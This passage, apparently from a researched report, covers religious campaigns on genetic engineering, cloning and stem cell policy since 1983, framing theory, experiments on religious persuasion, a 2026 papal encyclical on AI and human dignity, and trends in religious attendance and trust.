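Jeremy Rifkin, an activist and co-author of *Who Should Play God?*, wanted a stricter position. He drafted a resolution asking Congress to prohibit genetic engineering of human germline cells, which include sperm and eggs and pass their genes to later generations. He argued that once doctors changed genes to cure diabetes or cancer, they would have no logical place to stop before correcting short sight or left-handedness.

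Rifkin published the statement on 8 June 1983. Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (1983) reported that about 60 leaders had signed it, including Jerry Falwell of the Moral Majority and Jim Wallis of *Sojourners*, and called the alliance the first of its breadth that century to support a specific piece of legislation. Time's *Clergymen warn about the implications of genetic engineering* also reports signatures from the heads of several large Protestant denominations, 23 Catholic bishops, and Jewish leaders.

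*Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (Hilts, 1983) reports that some signers did not fully agree with the resolution. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman said he would not object to work that directly helped a living person. The Moral Majority's spokesman, Cal Thomas, said his group accepted gene engineering to cure diseases such as Tay-Sachs or cancer and wanted a federal commission to control it. John Allin, the head of the Episcopal Church, said the resolution was a way to encourage discussion. James Draper, president of the Southern Baptist Convention, did want a complete prohibition.

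Kelman and Thomas may not have contradicted themselves, because a germline ban would still allow somatic therapy, which changes only a patient's body cells and is not inherited. Splicing Life had already drawn this distinction, but Rifkin's argument that there was no place to stop after curing diabetes depended on rejecting it. The leaders had signed a text written by someone else, and some of them did not share its rationale. Five weeks earlier, the American Catholic bishops had approved their letter on nuclear war after two and a half years of drafting, and it was much harder for critics to find bishops who misunderstood that letter.

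Capron told Hilts that the resolution was "misguided and irresponsible" and that he feared the clergy had been misled. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate in biology, agreed that nobody should alter inherited genes yet, but accused the signers of ignoring children who would suffer from genetic diseases. The Association for Retarded Citizens opposed any limit that might block research into cures. Some Christians in science also objected less than the public did. In 1987 LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University, polled people at a conference of Christians in science. Christianity Today's *Should Christians Oppose Genetic Engineering?* reports that none thought it wrong to alter human cells to treat disease, compared with 42 percent in a national survey.

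Senator Mark Hatfield, who had proposed a nuclear freeze in 1979, put Rifkin's text in the *Congressional Record* two days after its release. Congress did not pass the ban. Rifkin's lawsuit in January 1989 had more immediate results. In *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, the surgeon Steven Rosenberg recalls that Rifkin's suit delayed the first approved transfer of a foreign gene into a patient by several months. Disabled people filled the meeting room to support him. In 1995, Rifkin returned to religious leaders with an appeal against patents on human and animal genes. BioCentury's *The potential for a bigger agenda* (1995) suggests that he gathered so many signatures partly because some of the wording was ambiguous.

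### One sentence in the federal rules

In April 1983, two months before Rifkin's statement, the NIH's advisory committee had agreed to help respond to *Splicing Life*. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) uses the committee's minutes to describe what happened next. In 1984 the NIH appointed a working group of 15 scientists, doctors, ethicists, lawyers and policy experts to review plans for gene therapy. Its members included Walters, Capron and James Childress, an ethicist who taught religious studies at the University of Virginia.

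On 1 April 1985 the group realized that its draft rules did not mention inherited genetic changes, so Childress, Capron and the biologist Susan Gottesman wrote a short passage about them over lunch. In the final text, the committee promised to consider somatic therapy but said that it would "not at present entertain proposals for germ-line alterations." The NIH's director cited this rule in 2015 when he refused to fund gene editing in human embryos, and it lasted until 2019.

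Two years after calling the religious leaders' statement irresponsible, Capron helped to write a milder version of what they had asked for. It is uncertain how much the religious leaders influenced this. Only 15 people or groups had commented on the draft rules, mostly about technical details. The methods used on animals often failed and sometimes produced malformed young, so no responsible doctor was ready to try them on people. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, had found no agreement on whether inherited changes were needed, feasible or ethical, and had recommended waiting for more public discussion.

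The religious campaign's most likely contribution was to make it useful for scientists to promise publicly not to do germline work. Walters and colleagues write that the working group wanted a "safe haven" for somatic research and needed to show the press and public that its rules covered nothing else. Researchers gave up almost nothing by not doing germline work in 1985. The working group rejected a secular organization's request for an outright ban and excluded germline work only "at present," which let it change its mind later.

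The rule also had large gaps. It governed only research with NIH money, and privately funded scientists could choose whether to submit their plans. Several congressional leaders wanted a new regulatory agency for human genetics, which would have been closer to the 1980 request, but the NIH committee headed it off by offering to review gene therapy itself. Congress created a small ethics committee in 1985, after Representative Al Gore proposed a successor to the presidential commission. The committee operated for eight months and never began the studies Congress had assigned it.

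*Splicing Life* had a longer influence than either religious statement. *Governing with public engagement* credits the report with reinforcing two boundaries in American policy, one between inherited and somatic changes and the other between medical treatment and other uses. The religious leaders of 1980 share some of the credit because they prompted the report, but the commissioners chose the boundaries.

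### Evans on the loss of theologians' influence

John Evans, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, argues in *Playing God?* (2001) that theologians lost control of this debate. In the 1950s and 1960s, some geneticists talked about improving the human species. Theologians challenged that aim and alarmed the public, and legislators began to consider restrictions. Scientists then narrowed their stated goal to relieving suffering and steered the debate from Congress to advisory commissions. The commissions needed reasoning that did not depend on religious faith, and the new profession of bioethics supplied it.

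Evans calls the older debate "thick" because people argued about whether the purpose was right. In a "thin" debate, people take a few purposes for granted, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' choices, and ask which methods serve them best. In a thick debate someone might ask whether parents should design their children at all, while in a thin one they would ask whether the procedure is safe and the parents have consented. Evans tracked the change by analyzing whom writers on genetic engineering cited, up to 1995. Lammers (2002), in *Squelching moral debate*, agrees and adds that the public also lost its say because legislators handed hard questions to the commissions.

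Splicing Life fits this account in part. The commissioners asked for distinctively religious concerns, concluded that thoughtful secular people shared them, and used little religious argument after that. But church bodies had chosen the scholars who said that genetic engineering was acceptable in principle, so the commission did not have to overrule theologians to reach its conclusion.

The bioethicist Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, admires the book but objects that Evans defines anyone who argues about ultimate purposes as not a bioethicist. This definition excludes Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom most people in the field regard as founders, so it is unsurprising that the remaining bioethicists argue thinly. Wolpe also thinks public commissions in a democracy probably should avoid ultimate purposes, which citizens can debate in newspapers and churches. The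 philosopher Juho Ritola, in a review also titled *Playing God?*, points out that people who judge acts by their consequences can argue about ultimate purposes too, and that nobody has given "playing God" a workable meaning.

Wolpe's first objection is a serious problem for the claim about the whole profession. Evans's argument about commissions is stronger, as the cloning commission soon showed. But religious groups could also take their case from the commissions to Congress, where they had allies and voters behind them.

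### Cloning and the 1997 commission

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by placing the nucleus of an adult cell in an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to advise him on cloning people. In March the commission heard Catholic, Protestant, Jewish and Muslim scholars. The Catholic and Protestant witnesses mostly opposed cloning a person, while the rabbis could imagine rare cases in which it might be acceptable.

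The commissioners gave religious views a chapter in their June report. But they based their main recommendation, a temporary legal ban on creating a child by cloning, on the danger to the child. They could all agree on safety, while the religious witnesses had disagreed with one another. This closely matches what Evans describes. A safety argument weakens as a technique improves, so the opponents who thought cloning wrong in itself had won only provisional support.

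Cook-Deegan advised the commission that precise bans often prohibit things nobody meant to prohibit. For example, a woman can carry a disease in her mitochondria, small structures outside the cell's nucleus that have their own genes. Doctors might prevent her child from inheriting it by moving the nucleus of her egg into a healthy donor's egg. The child would inherit the donor's mitochondria, so a German law against inherited changes would very likely make the procedure a crime. He suggested that a review body could judge such cases one at a time.

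### How embryo research lost federal money

Embryo research had already become a yearly fight over federal funding. The NIH could not fund research on in vitro fertilization (IVF) without approval from a board that the federal government let lapse in 1980. Congress removed the approval requirement in 1993. An NIH panel then recommended funding some embryo research, and opponents in Congress responded with the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, first passed in 1996. It bars federal money for creating embryos for research and for research that destroys them.

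Sponsors attached the amendment to the annual bill that funds the health, labor and education departments, which few members would block over embryo research if it meant shutting the departments down. Cook-Deegan explains that disagreement over that research had blocked the ordinary law authorizing the NIH's work, whereas the funding bills have to pass every year.

In 1998 researchers in Wisconsin, working without federal money, isolated embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists hoped to use them to replace tissue lost to diabetes, Parkinson's disease or spinal injuries, but collecting them destroyed an embryo a few days old. Government lawyers decided that the amendment did not cover work on cells that others had already extracted.

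On 9 August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding to stem cell lines (self-renewing cultures) that already existed. He said there were more than 60, but only about 20 turned out to be usable. The Catholic bishops' conference objected because he had allowed any funding at all, while several prominent evangelicals accepted the compromise.

### Votes on cloning and stem cells

Scientists also wanted to clone embryos to obtain stem cells, perhaps matched to a patient. Opponents therefore asked Congress to ban all human cloning, whether for research or to produce a child.

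| Date | Who voted | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | House of Representatives | Ban all human cloning | Passed, 265–162 |
| February 2003 | House of Representatives | Ban all human cloning | Passed, 241–155 |
| November 2004 | California voters | Spend $3 billion on stem cell research | Passed with 59% |
| March 2005 | UN General Assembly | Urge governments to prohibit human cloning (non-binding) | Passed, 84–34, with 37 abstentions |
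| July 2006 | Congress | Fund research on more stem cell lines | Passed; Bush vetoed it |
| November 2006 | Missouri voters | Protect stem cell research in the state constitution | Passed with 51% |
| June 2007 | Congress | Fund research on more stem cell lines | Passed; Bush vetoed it |
| November 2007 | New Jersey voters | Borrow $450 million for stem cell research | Failed with 47% |
| November 2008 | Michigan voters | Allow research on embryos left over from fertility treatment | Passed with 53% |

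The Senate never voted on either House bill. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored a matching Senate ban. Dianne Feinstein, Edward Kennedy, Arlen Specter and Orrin Hatch proposed to ban only the cloning of children and let research continue. Neither side could count on the 60 votes needed to end debate, and in 2002 they failed to agree on terms for a vote.

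In July 2002 Bush's own bioethics council also split. All its members opposed cloning to produce children, but ten wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning for research and seven wanted to allow it under regulation.

Governments divided along the same line at the United Nations. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban the cloning of children, which nearly every country supported. The United States, Costa Rica and the Holy See wanted the ban to cover research cloning too. In November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 for a motion from Iran, on behalf of Islamic countries, to postpone the question. The governments settled for the 2005 declaration, which had the wording the Holy See and its allies wanted but was not a binding treaty. Countries such as Britain that allowed research cloning said they would continue.

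### Why the coalition won on funding and lost on a ban

The rules of Congress favored the coalition on funding and its opponents on cloning. Once the Dickey-Wicker Amendment was in the funding bill, its supporters only had to prevent a majority from removing it. Bush could set the 2001 limits without a vote, and his opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers to override his vetoes. A cloning ban required a new law, which 41 senators could block.

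People who were unsure about embryos could also more easily oppose public funding for the research than support a criminal ban on it. Someone who does not think a five-day-old embryo is a person may still feel that taxpayers who do should not have to pay for destroying it. The House bill included prison terms of up to ten years for scientists, and a senator had to be fairly confident that the research was wrong before voting for it.

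Opponents of cloning could probably have gotten a narrower law. About nine in ten Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong, and both Senate bills would have made it a crime to produce a cloned child. But a law that banned only the implanting of cloned embryos would have let laboratories create them and, in effect, required their destruction. Catholic bishops and anti-abortion groups considered that worse than no law. Their reasoning was consistent, but it left the United States without a federal law against producing cloned children, which almost everyone opposed. Rhys Williams observed that religious movements struggle with compromise. That fits the cloning debate better than the debt relief campaign, in which American churches accepted conditions they disliked.

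Patients were the strongest advocates for embryonic stem cell research. The actors Christopher Reeve, who was paralyzed, and Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, lobbied for it, as did Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's. Diabetes charities brought children to Capitol Hill. The Association for Retarded Citizens had made a similar case against Rifkin's statement in 1983, but inherited gene therapy was then too remote for patients to organize around. By 2001 patients believed treatment might come in time to help them. Opponents had to argue for protecting microscopic embryos while facing constituents in wheelchairs, although no embryonic stem cell treatment yet existed.

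Several conservative Republicans changed sides. Hatch, a Mormon who opposed abortion, argued that human life begins in the womb, not in a laboratory dish. In 2005 Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate and a surgeon, broke with Bush over funding for stem cell research. Not all religious teaching opposed the research, and these senators would have been hard to win over if it had.

The Catholic Church firmly opposed experiments on embryos. In a 1982 speech that *Splicing Life* quotes, John Paul II approved of gene therapy for the sick but condemned such experiments, because no one may exploit a human being "from conception to death." The Vatican's *Dignitas Personae* (2008) devoted one of its three parts to the manipulation of embryos and human genes. Most evangelical organizations agreed with the Catholic position on embryos. Orthodox Jewish groups, which usually sided with conservatives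 on moral questions, supported stem cell research because Jewish law gives an embryo outside the womb a much lower status than a fetus. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) and the Episcopal Church endorsed research on leftover embryos, and many Muslim scholars hold that the soul enters the fetus weeks or months after conception. Legislators on either side of the issue could therefore find clergy who agreed with them.

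The coalition's progressive members were too few to fill the gap. They could add some votes in the House, where 63 Democrats voted for the 2001 bill, but they did not bring enough Senate Democrats with them. Rifkin supported a ban on research cloning, as did some environmentalists and women's health advocates, who feared that laboratories would pay poor women for their eggs. The secular Center for Genetics and Society (CGS) collected religious statements for its lobbying and quoted the 1983 letter. But many of these progressives supported abortion rights and would rather have had a temporary halt than a law that treated embryos as persons.

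Missouri's 2006 amendment passed by about 50,000 votes out of more than two million. The Catholic bishops and Southern Baptists campaigned against it, while a wealthy couple who had founded a medical research institute paid most of the roughly $30 million spent in its favor. John Danforth, a former Republican senator and an Episcopal priest, also backed it. Supporters presented the amendment as a ban on cloning because it prohibited cloning a child, and opponents called that deceptive. The New Jersey vote is harder to interpret because many people there objected to more state debt.

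### The law since the vetoes

In November 2007 Japanese and American teams reported that they had turned ordinary skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells. Catholic bishops welcomed the method because it destroys no embryos, and it made the debate much less urgent. President Obama lifted Bush's limits in March 2009, which let the NIH fund work on newer lines from leftover IVF embryos, though the Dickey-Wicker Amendment still prevented it from paying to create the lines. Scientists in Oregon used private money when they finally obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo in 2013.

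Congress has never banned human cloning. Some states prohibit all of it, some prohibit only cloning to produce children, and others have no law on it. Congress has kept renewing the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which began as a one-year restriction. Cook-Deegan had already noticed that withholding money moved IVF research into private clinics, where the government could not control or easily monitor it. The same happened with stem cell research, although California attached ethical rules to its grants.

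Inherited genetic changes, the subject of Rifkin's statement, now face a stricter barrier than the old NIH sentence. Since 2016 Congress has included a clause in the annual funding bills that bars the Food and Drug Administration from acknowledging an application to produce a baby with such changes. Trials need the agency's approval, so the clause effectively bans them, even at private clinics, for as long as Congress renews it. Catholic moral theology is less settled. The Catholic ethicist Jones concludes in *Germ-line genetic engineering* that popes and Vatican offices have not resolved the main questions.

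Walters and colleagues explain that the clause's sponsors were aiming at genetically modified embryos, but it also blocks the egg transfer that could spare a child its mother's mitochondrial disease. Cook-Deegan had described this case in 1997. Britain licenses the procedure case by case, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight healthy babies had been born through it.

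## Scriptural and theological frames: why some religious language persuaded and some did not

Religious leaders warned President Carter about people who would "play God" with genes, and a presidential commission had to work out what the phrase meant. Jubilee 2000 took its demand from Leviticus, and church members understood it at once. Sociologists of social movements explain such differences by how well a campaign's frame fits what its audience already believes, but most of their evidence comes from campaigns that succeeded. Experiments, which can separate religious wording from the argument, have found much smaller effects than campaigners usually expect.

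### How frames work

Framing theory grew partly out of research on religion. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) draws on fieldwork in the peace movement, several neighborhood groups and two religious movements. It describes four ways in which organizers align their view of an issue with that of possible recruits. Organizers can look for people who already agree with them (bridging) or remind people of a value they hold but rarely act on (amplification). They can also take up other concerns of the people they want to recruit (extension) or persuade people to see the issue in a new way (transformation).

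Frame transformation is the hardest. Jubilee 2000 mostly used amplification, since churchgoers already valued mercy toward poor debtors. In 1983 the Catholic bishops attempted something closer to transformation when they told a country that relied on nuclear threats that such threats were barely tolerable, and Catholic opinion shifted for about a year.

In 1988 David Snow and Robert Benford listed three tasks for a frame, which Ketelaars (2016) explains in *What strikes the responsive chord*. Campaigners have to identify a problem and who is to blame for it, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to act, since someone can accept the problem and the remedy and still not take part. Benford and Snow (2000) added in *Framing Processes and Social Movements* that a frame works better when it is credible, because the facts seem to support it and people trust the speaker. It also has to matter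 to the audience, which is more likely if it touches their central beliefs, their own experience or stories they know.

The theory is easy to apply after the fact but hard to test. Benford (1997) criticized researchers, himself included, for starting with a successful movement, working back to its language and treating that language as the cause of its success. A frame may look well chosen only because the campaign won for some other reason, such as the low cost of debt relief.

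### Five religious frames

| Frame | Basis | What campaigners asked for | Whom it put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just war | Church teaching against killing civilians and causing disproportionate harm | No attacks on cities and no first use of nuclear weapons | Pacifists, and officials who thought the rules weakened deterrence |
| Care for creation | Genesis 2:15, in which God puts Adam in a garden to tend it | Less pollution and lower greenhouse gas emissions | Many American conservatives |
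| Release from debt | Leviticus 25 | Cancellation of the poorest countries' debts by the end of 2000 | Campaigners in the South who considered the debts illegitimate |
| "Playing God" | No single text | Oversight of genetic engineering, and later a ban on inherited changes | Scientists, patients' groups and theologians who saw people as co-creators with God |
| The image of God | Genesis 1:27, in which God creates human beings in his own image | Protection for embryos, migrants and others | People who disagreed about who counts as a person |

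Release from debt was the only one of the five frames that included a remedy, since Leviticus specifies both what to do and when to do it. It was also awkward for Christian officials to reject debt relief, because they had to explain why the passage did not apply.

People used the phrase "playing God" to express alarm and accuse scientists of arrogance, but it did not specify where scientists should stop. Religious leaders who disagreed about curing inherited diseases could therefore sign the same statement in 1983, and critics soon noticed their disagreement.

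Just-war teaching had an advantage outside the churches because the laws of war also protect civilians. The bishops and William Clark could argue about targeting in terms that both accepted. By contrast, Raymond Hunthausen, the Catholic archbishop of Seattle, told his people that security did not lie in "demonic weapons," as The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1982. That might move a congregation, but a defense official could do little except disagree. But strong demands did not always put off conservative churchgoers. In September 1982 the American Lutheran Church, which one of its own officials called politically and theologically conservative, voted overwhelmingly to work for the elimination of nuclear weapons. Half the delegates were lay people, so this was not only the clergy's view.

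Care for creation was the easiest frame for religions to share. In August 2015, Muslim scholars and activists in Istanbul issued the Islamic Declaration on Global Climate Change. They drew on the Qur'an's teaching that God made people caretakers of the earth and set the world in balance, and asked rich countries and oil-producing states to phase out greenhouse gas emissions by mid-century. Several of the oil producers had Muslim governments, which knew the same verses but had large revenues to lose. In Genesis 1:28, God gives people dominion over other living things, which some Christians have taken as permission to use nature as they like.

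Jewish campaigners against nuclear weapons used the story of Noah. The Shalom Center, which the writer Arthur Waskow founded in 1983, compared nuclear war to the flood, with fire in place of water. The comparison fit the danger well, but a familiar story was not enough to mobilize most American Jews, who stayed out of the nuclear freeze campaign.

The belief that every person bears God's image is so widely accepted that people can use it to support opposite policies. In the American stem cell debate, both sides could appeal to compassion, for patients or for embryos, and the main dispute was whether an embryo was a person. Immigration was a better test of this frame because no one disputes that migrants are people. In 2013 evangelical leaders campaigned for immigration reform that respected the "God-given dignity" of everyone. Nearly 150 well-known evangelicals took part, according to Djupe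 (2017), and their allies spent millions. The bill passed the Senate by 68 votes to 32, but House Republicans never brought it to a vote. The leaders had a fitting frame and a trusted messenger, but as with the cloning ban, they could not overcome opposition from the legislators who controlled the next step.

### The end times as a reason not to act

Some American fundamentalists believed that the Bible had foretold a nuclear war. The historian Paul Boyer traced this belief in *When Time Shall Be No More* (1992). The belief came mainly from dispensationalism, a way of reading prophecy that spread from Britain in the nineteenth century. Dispensationalists expect Christ to take true believers up to heaven before a period of terrible suffering, which ends with the battle of Armageddon and his return.

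After 1945, popular writers on prophecy connected nuclear weapons with 2 Peter 3:10, which predicts that "the elements shall melt with fervent heat." Many identified Gog, the invader of Israel in Ezekiel 38, with the Soviet Union. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) sold millions of copies. In Snow and Benford's terms, these writers gave a vivid diagnosis but left no remedy. If God has decided that the war will happen, no treaty can prevent it, and believers who expect to be in heaven by then have less reason to try. The historian Paul Boyer worried that these believers would passively accept the arms race, though he did not think most of them wanted a nuclear war.

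It is much less certain that this belief held back the freeze campaign. Evangelicals backed a freeze about as strongly as other Americans did, so people could apparently believe that nuclear war was inevitable and still support one. The Monitor mentioned fundamentalists who held that belief, but it found no sign that the smaller conservative denominations were organizing against the freeze. The Moral Majority did campaign against it, but its main public argument was that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union. Fatalism may have affected organizing more than it affected support, since few evangelical churches discussed war and peace, but many of them also avoided political subjects for other reasons.

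Ronald Reagan was interested in biblical prophecy and also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In a 1984 debate with Walter Mondale, a journalist asked him about Armageddon. Reagan replied that nobody knew whether it was a thousand years away or would come the day after tomorrow, and that he had never planned on that basis.

Other Christians also cited the Bible in answering the fatalists. In Matthew 24:36 Jesus says that nobody knows the day or the hour, so no one can assume that a particular war is the final one. The prophet Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but its people repent and God spares the city. On this reading, a prophecy of destruction is a warning that people can still heed. Billy Graham, who believed firmly in Christ's return, took a similar view in *Approaching Hoofbeats* (1983), his book on the four horsemen of Revelation. This argument suits a conservative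 congregation because, unlike the argument that the prophecies are only symbolic, it does not require anyone to give up belief in the second coming.

### Experiments on the messenger and the wording

In *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, Sarkar and Coppock (2026) report that the earliest experiment on religion and politics they could find was McKeown and Carlson's 1987 study of religious elites, which found no effect. Nobody published another until 2010. Researchers have since run dozens, mostly in the United States, Africa and the Middle East among the 43 whose original data Sarkar and Coppock collected. They recalculated every result by the same method and put all the answers on a scale of 0 to 100.

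The experiments make three comparisons. Some compare people who read a religious message with people who read nothing or something unrelated, such as a weather report. Others compare a religious message with a secular one that has similar content, such as a biblical appeal for charity with an appeal to common humanity, which isolates the effect of the religious wording. The rest tell people that a religious leader supports a policy, which isolates the effect of the messenger.

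| Comparison | Results | Average change (points) | Standard error | Significantly positive | Significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message against none | 36 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 1 |
| Religious against secular message | 14 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Religious leader's endorsement | 8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2 | 0 |

The average effect was one point. Its standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the average, was also about one point, so the true effect could easily be zero. Sarkar and Coppock also compared members of the religion concerned with everyone else, and more devout people with less devout ones. Only 3 of the 66 comparisons showed a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. Some of these groups were small, so there could still be a modest extra effect on believers.

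Effects varied widely around the averages. A Hindu message against sectarianism moved opinion by 11 points in India, a message about forgiving former fighters by 10 in Nigeria, and one of the Muslim messages tested in Egypt by 8. Sarkar and Coppock say they do not know why these worked and others did not. Messages that resembled real religious communication did about 3 points better than artificial ones, but they thought of that explanation after seeing the results, so it is tentative. They also found that 64 percent of the papers' abstracts reported a positive effect, which helps explain why earlier reviews were more optimistic.

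In an experiment on the stem cell debate with Canadians and Americans, the political scientists Levine and Stephenson varied the framing of the issue and whether the source was religious or political. The framing changed the opinions of Canadian Catholics but not those of other Canadians, and nothing significantly changed American opinion. That could mean that Canadian Catholics were still making up their minds, while Americans had already heard years of argument. The effect on Canadian Catholics may also be due to chance, since the experiment compared several groups.

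Some campaigners put more hope in moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of the other side's values. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had one group read about the harm humans do to nature, another about pollution as contamination, with pictures of filthy water and garbage, and a third about something unrelated. After reading about contamination, conservatives were about as favorable to environmental protection as liberals. Purity matters in many religions, so preachers could easily use the idea. But Sarkar and Coppock's collection includes several later American experiments on a related appeal, the Christian duty to care for the environment, and their overall average gives no reason to expect a large effect from religious wording alone.

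These experiments seem to conflict with *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* and with the surveys after *Laudato si'*, which found the largest changes among committed Catholics. But outside an experiment, committed Catholics read church newspapers and have friends who discuss the bishops, so they hear the message more often than others do. That repetition may explain their larger response, in which case a campaign would gain more from repeating its message than from finding a better verse.

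Religious audiences may also influence their leaders. *Political Responsiveness and Centralized Religious Leaders* found that what popes say does not reliably predict Catholic opinion, and that popes instead respond to the concerns of Catholics. When a pope's words seem to fit his audience well, it may be because he was already responding to its concerns.

### The frames in *Magnifica Humanitas*

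Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 25 May 2026. David Scheffer's *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the document's aim as shaping AI rather than dismantling it. Leo addresses all Christians, and his main theme is the dignity of every human person, which continues the image-of-God frame.

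Leo also returns to slavery, which the jubilee in Leviticus was partly meant to end. He asks pardon for the Church's part in the slave trade, then warns of a new slavery "fueled by economic chains and digital infrastructures." By starting with the Church's own guilt, he avoids the objection that African campaigners had made to the word "forgiveness." The remedies he names, which are transparent supply chains, ethical checks by companies, and cooperation among digital platforms, are far more specific than a warning about playing God.

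Like Francis, Leo blames systems as well as individuals. He writes that some economic and cultural structures produce inequality "almost automatically," and he wants public oversight of data and technology so that profit is not the only guide. The argument fits AI, where many companies and governments contribute to the same outcome. It also makes it harder to say who should change course first, whereas debt campaigners could name the creditors.

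Leo's largest break is with just-war theory, the basis of the American bishops' 1983 letter, which he calls "now outdated." He still accepts self-defense "in the strictest sense," and he wants the most rigorous ethical limits on AI in war. The historic peace churches will probably welcome the break, while Catholic officers and officials lose a vocabulary for arguing with the Church. Scheffer approves of Leo's position and finds it well grounded in the UN Charter and the laws of war, which protect civilians without any theology. But he points out that Ukraine uses AI in drones to defend itself against Russia, and doubts that many people would deny such weapons to a country fighting for its survival.

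Scheffer reads the encyclical as a bold update of corporate social responsibility, the idea that companies owe something to society beyond profit. A secular lawyer can thus make Leo's case without its religious basis, and the experiments suggest that it loses little persuasive force that way. Scheffer's intended readers may be harder to reach, since he also notes that chief executives have gone almost silent on social issues.

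## How many people religious bodies can still reach

If repeating a message matters more than wording it well, a religious campaign needs people who attend regularly. When the American Catholic bishops published their letter on nuclear war in 1983, about 70 percent of Americans belonged to a house of worship. The latest figure is 45 percent. But the number of adults at a service in a typical week has hardly changed, because the population has grown while the share who attend has fallen. Trust in organized religion has dropped much further than attendance and now varies widely by political party.

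### Membership, attendance and trust since 1983

Nearly all the figures below come from the polling company Gallup. The Biblical Recorder reports Gallup's membership figures, and Gallup itself reports the attendance figures. The 1983 confidence figure is in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Reported confidence in selected institutions*, and the latest is in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026).

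| Share of American adults who | 1983 | About 2000 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belong to a house of worship | About 70% | 70% | 45% |
| Attended a service in the past seven days | 40% | 44% | 31% (2023) |
| Identify with a religion | About 93% | About 86% | 70% (2026) |
| Have a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in organized religion | 62% | 56% | 33% (2026) |

The row on religious identity uses the General Social Survey for the first two dates and Pew for the last, so some of the drop may come from the change of method. People tend to report having no religion more readily in online surveys than to an interviewer. Gallup's *Americans' Religious Engagement Holds at Lower Levels*, which relies on interviews, puts the share with no religion at 24 percent in 2025, while Pew's figures imply nearly 30.

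The 31 percent of adults who attended in 2023 include 5 percent who took part remotely. The other 26 percent, about 68 million people, went in person. In 1983, 40 percent of a much smaller adult population attended, which was also about 68 million people. Both totals are probably too high, because people overstate how often they go. The economist Devin Pope used phone location data to estimate that about 5 percent of Americans attend weekly, while roughly 22 percent tell pollsters they do. If people exaggerated as much in 1983, the comparison still holds.

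The fall in confidence matters more to peace campaigns than the fall in attendance. In 1983, 62 percent of Americans had confidence in churches and 53 percent had confidence in the military. By June 2026, confidence in churches had fallen to 33 percent, while confidence in the military had risen to 61 percent. Organized religion still ranked fifth of the 17 institutions Gallup asked about, ahead of the medical system (28 percent), large technology companies (20 percent) and Congress (9 percent).

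### The mainline churches

The mainline Protestant churches, the older and mostly more liberal denominations that endorsed the nuclear freeze, have shrunk fastest. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) had about 3.1 million members when its northern and southern branches united in 1983, and about 1.05 million at the end of 2024. The Episcopal Church had about 2.8 million in 1980 and has about 1.5 million now. The United Methodist Church lost about 7,600 congregations, a quarter of its American total, between 2019 and 2023 in a dispute over homosexuality.

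Pew's Religious Landscape Study, a survey of more than 35,000 adults, found that the mainline Protestant share of the population fell from 18 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2023–24. The evangelical share fell less, from 26 to 23 percent. A campaign that relied on the same denominations as the nuclear freeze campaign would therefore start with far fewer members, and probably with fewer national staff to write study guides and lobby Congress.

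### Britain and the wider world

Jubilee 2000 began in Britain, where a census of English churches in 1998 counted about 3.7 million people at Sunday services, 7.5 percent of the population. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026), based on the British Social Attitudes survey, finds that 5 percent of adults in Britain attended a Christian service weekly in 2025, down from 8 percent in 2018. The census and the survey are not directly comparable, but few researchers doubt that attendance has fallen. Among people aged 70 and over, the group most likely to have joined the human chain in Birmingham, weekly attendance halved from 18 percent in 2017 to 9 percent in 2025.

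On average, 83 percent of adults worldwide say religion is important in their daily lives, according to Zeale's *Gallup finds decline in US religiosity is one of the largest ever*. In the United States, the share fell from 66 percent in 2015 to 49 percent in 2025, one of the largest ten-year drops Gallup has recorded in any country. Sub-Saharan Africa overtook Europe as the region with the most Christians during the 2010s, and by 2020 it had about 31 percent of the world's Christians, compared with Europe's 22 percent.

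The growth of churches in Africa helps more in campaigns where every government's vote counts equally, such as the one for the nuclear weapons ban. African churches have little influence on the elections or budgets of the countries that own nuclear weapons.

### Whether the decline has stopped

In 2025 the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, which reported a 12-point rise in churchgoing among young people, based on data from the polling company YouGov. In March 2026 YouGov said that some of the answers appeared to be fraudulent, and the Bible Society called the survey sample "faulty" (Church Times, *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a ‘faulty’*, 2026). The society still maintains that Christianity is growing in Britain (Religion News Service, *UK’s Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival*, 2026).

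Others had doubted the report before YouGov found the problem. The Christian Post's *Surveys showing Christian resurgence among young adults in UK may be 'misleading'* (2026) describes a Pew analysis from that winter. YouGov surveys people who sign up to answer questions, usually for a small reward, and some of them answer carelessly or lie about their age. British Social Attitudes selects addresses at random, which makes such answers much less likely. It found that 4 percent of adults under 35 attended a Christian service weekly in 2025, compared with 5 percent in 2017.

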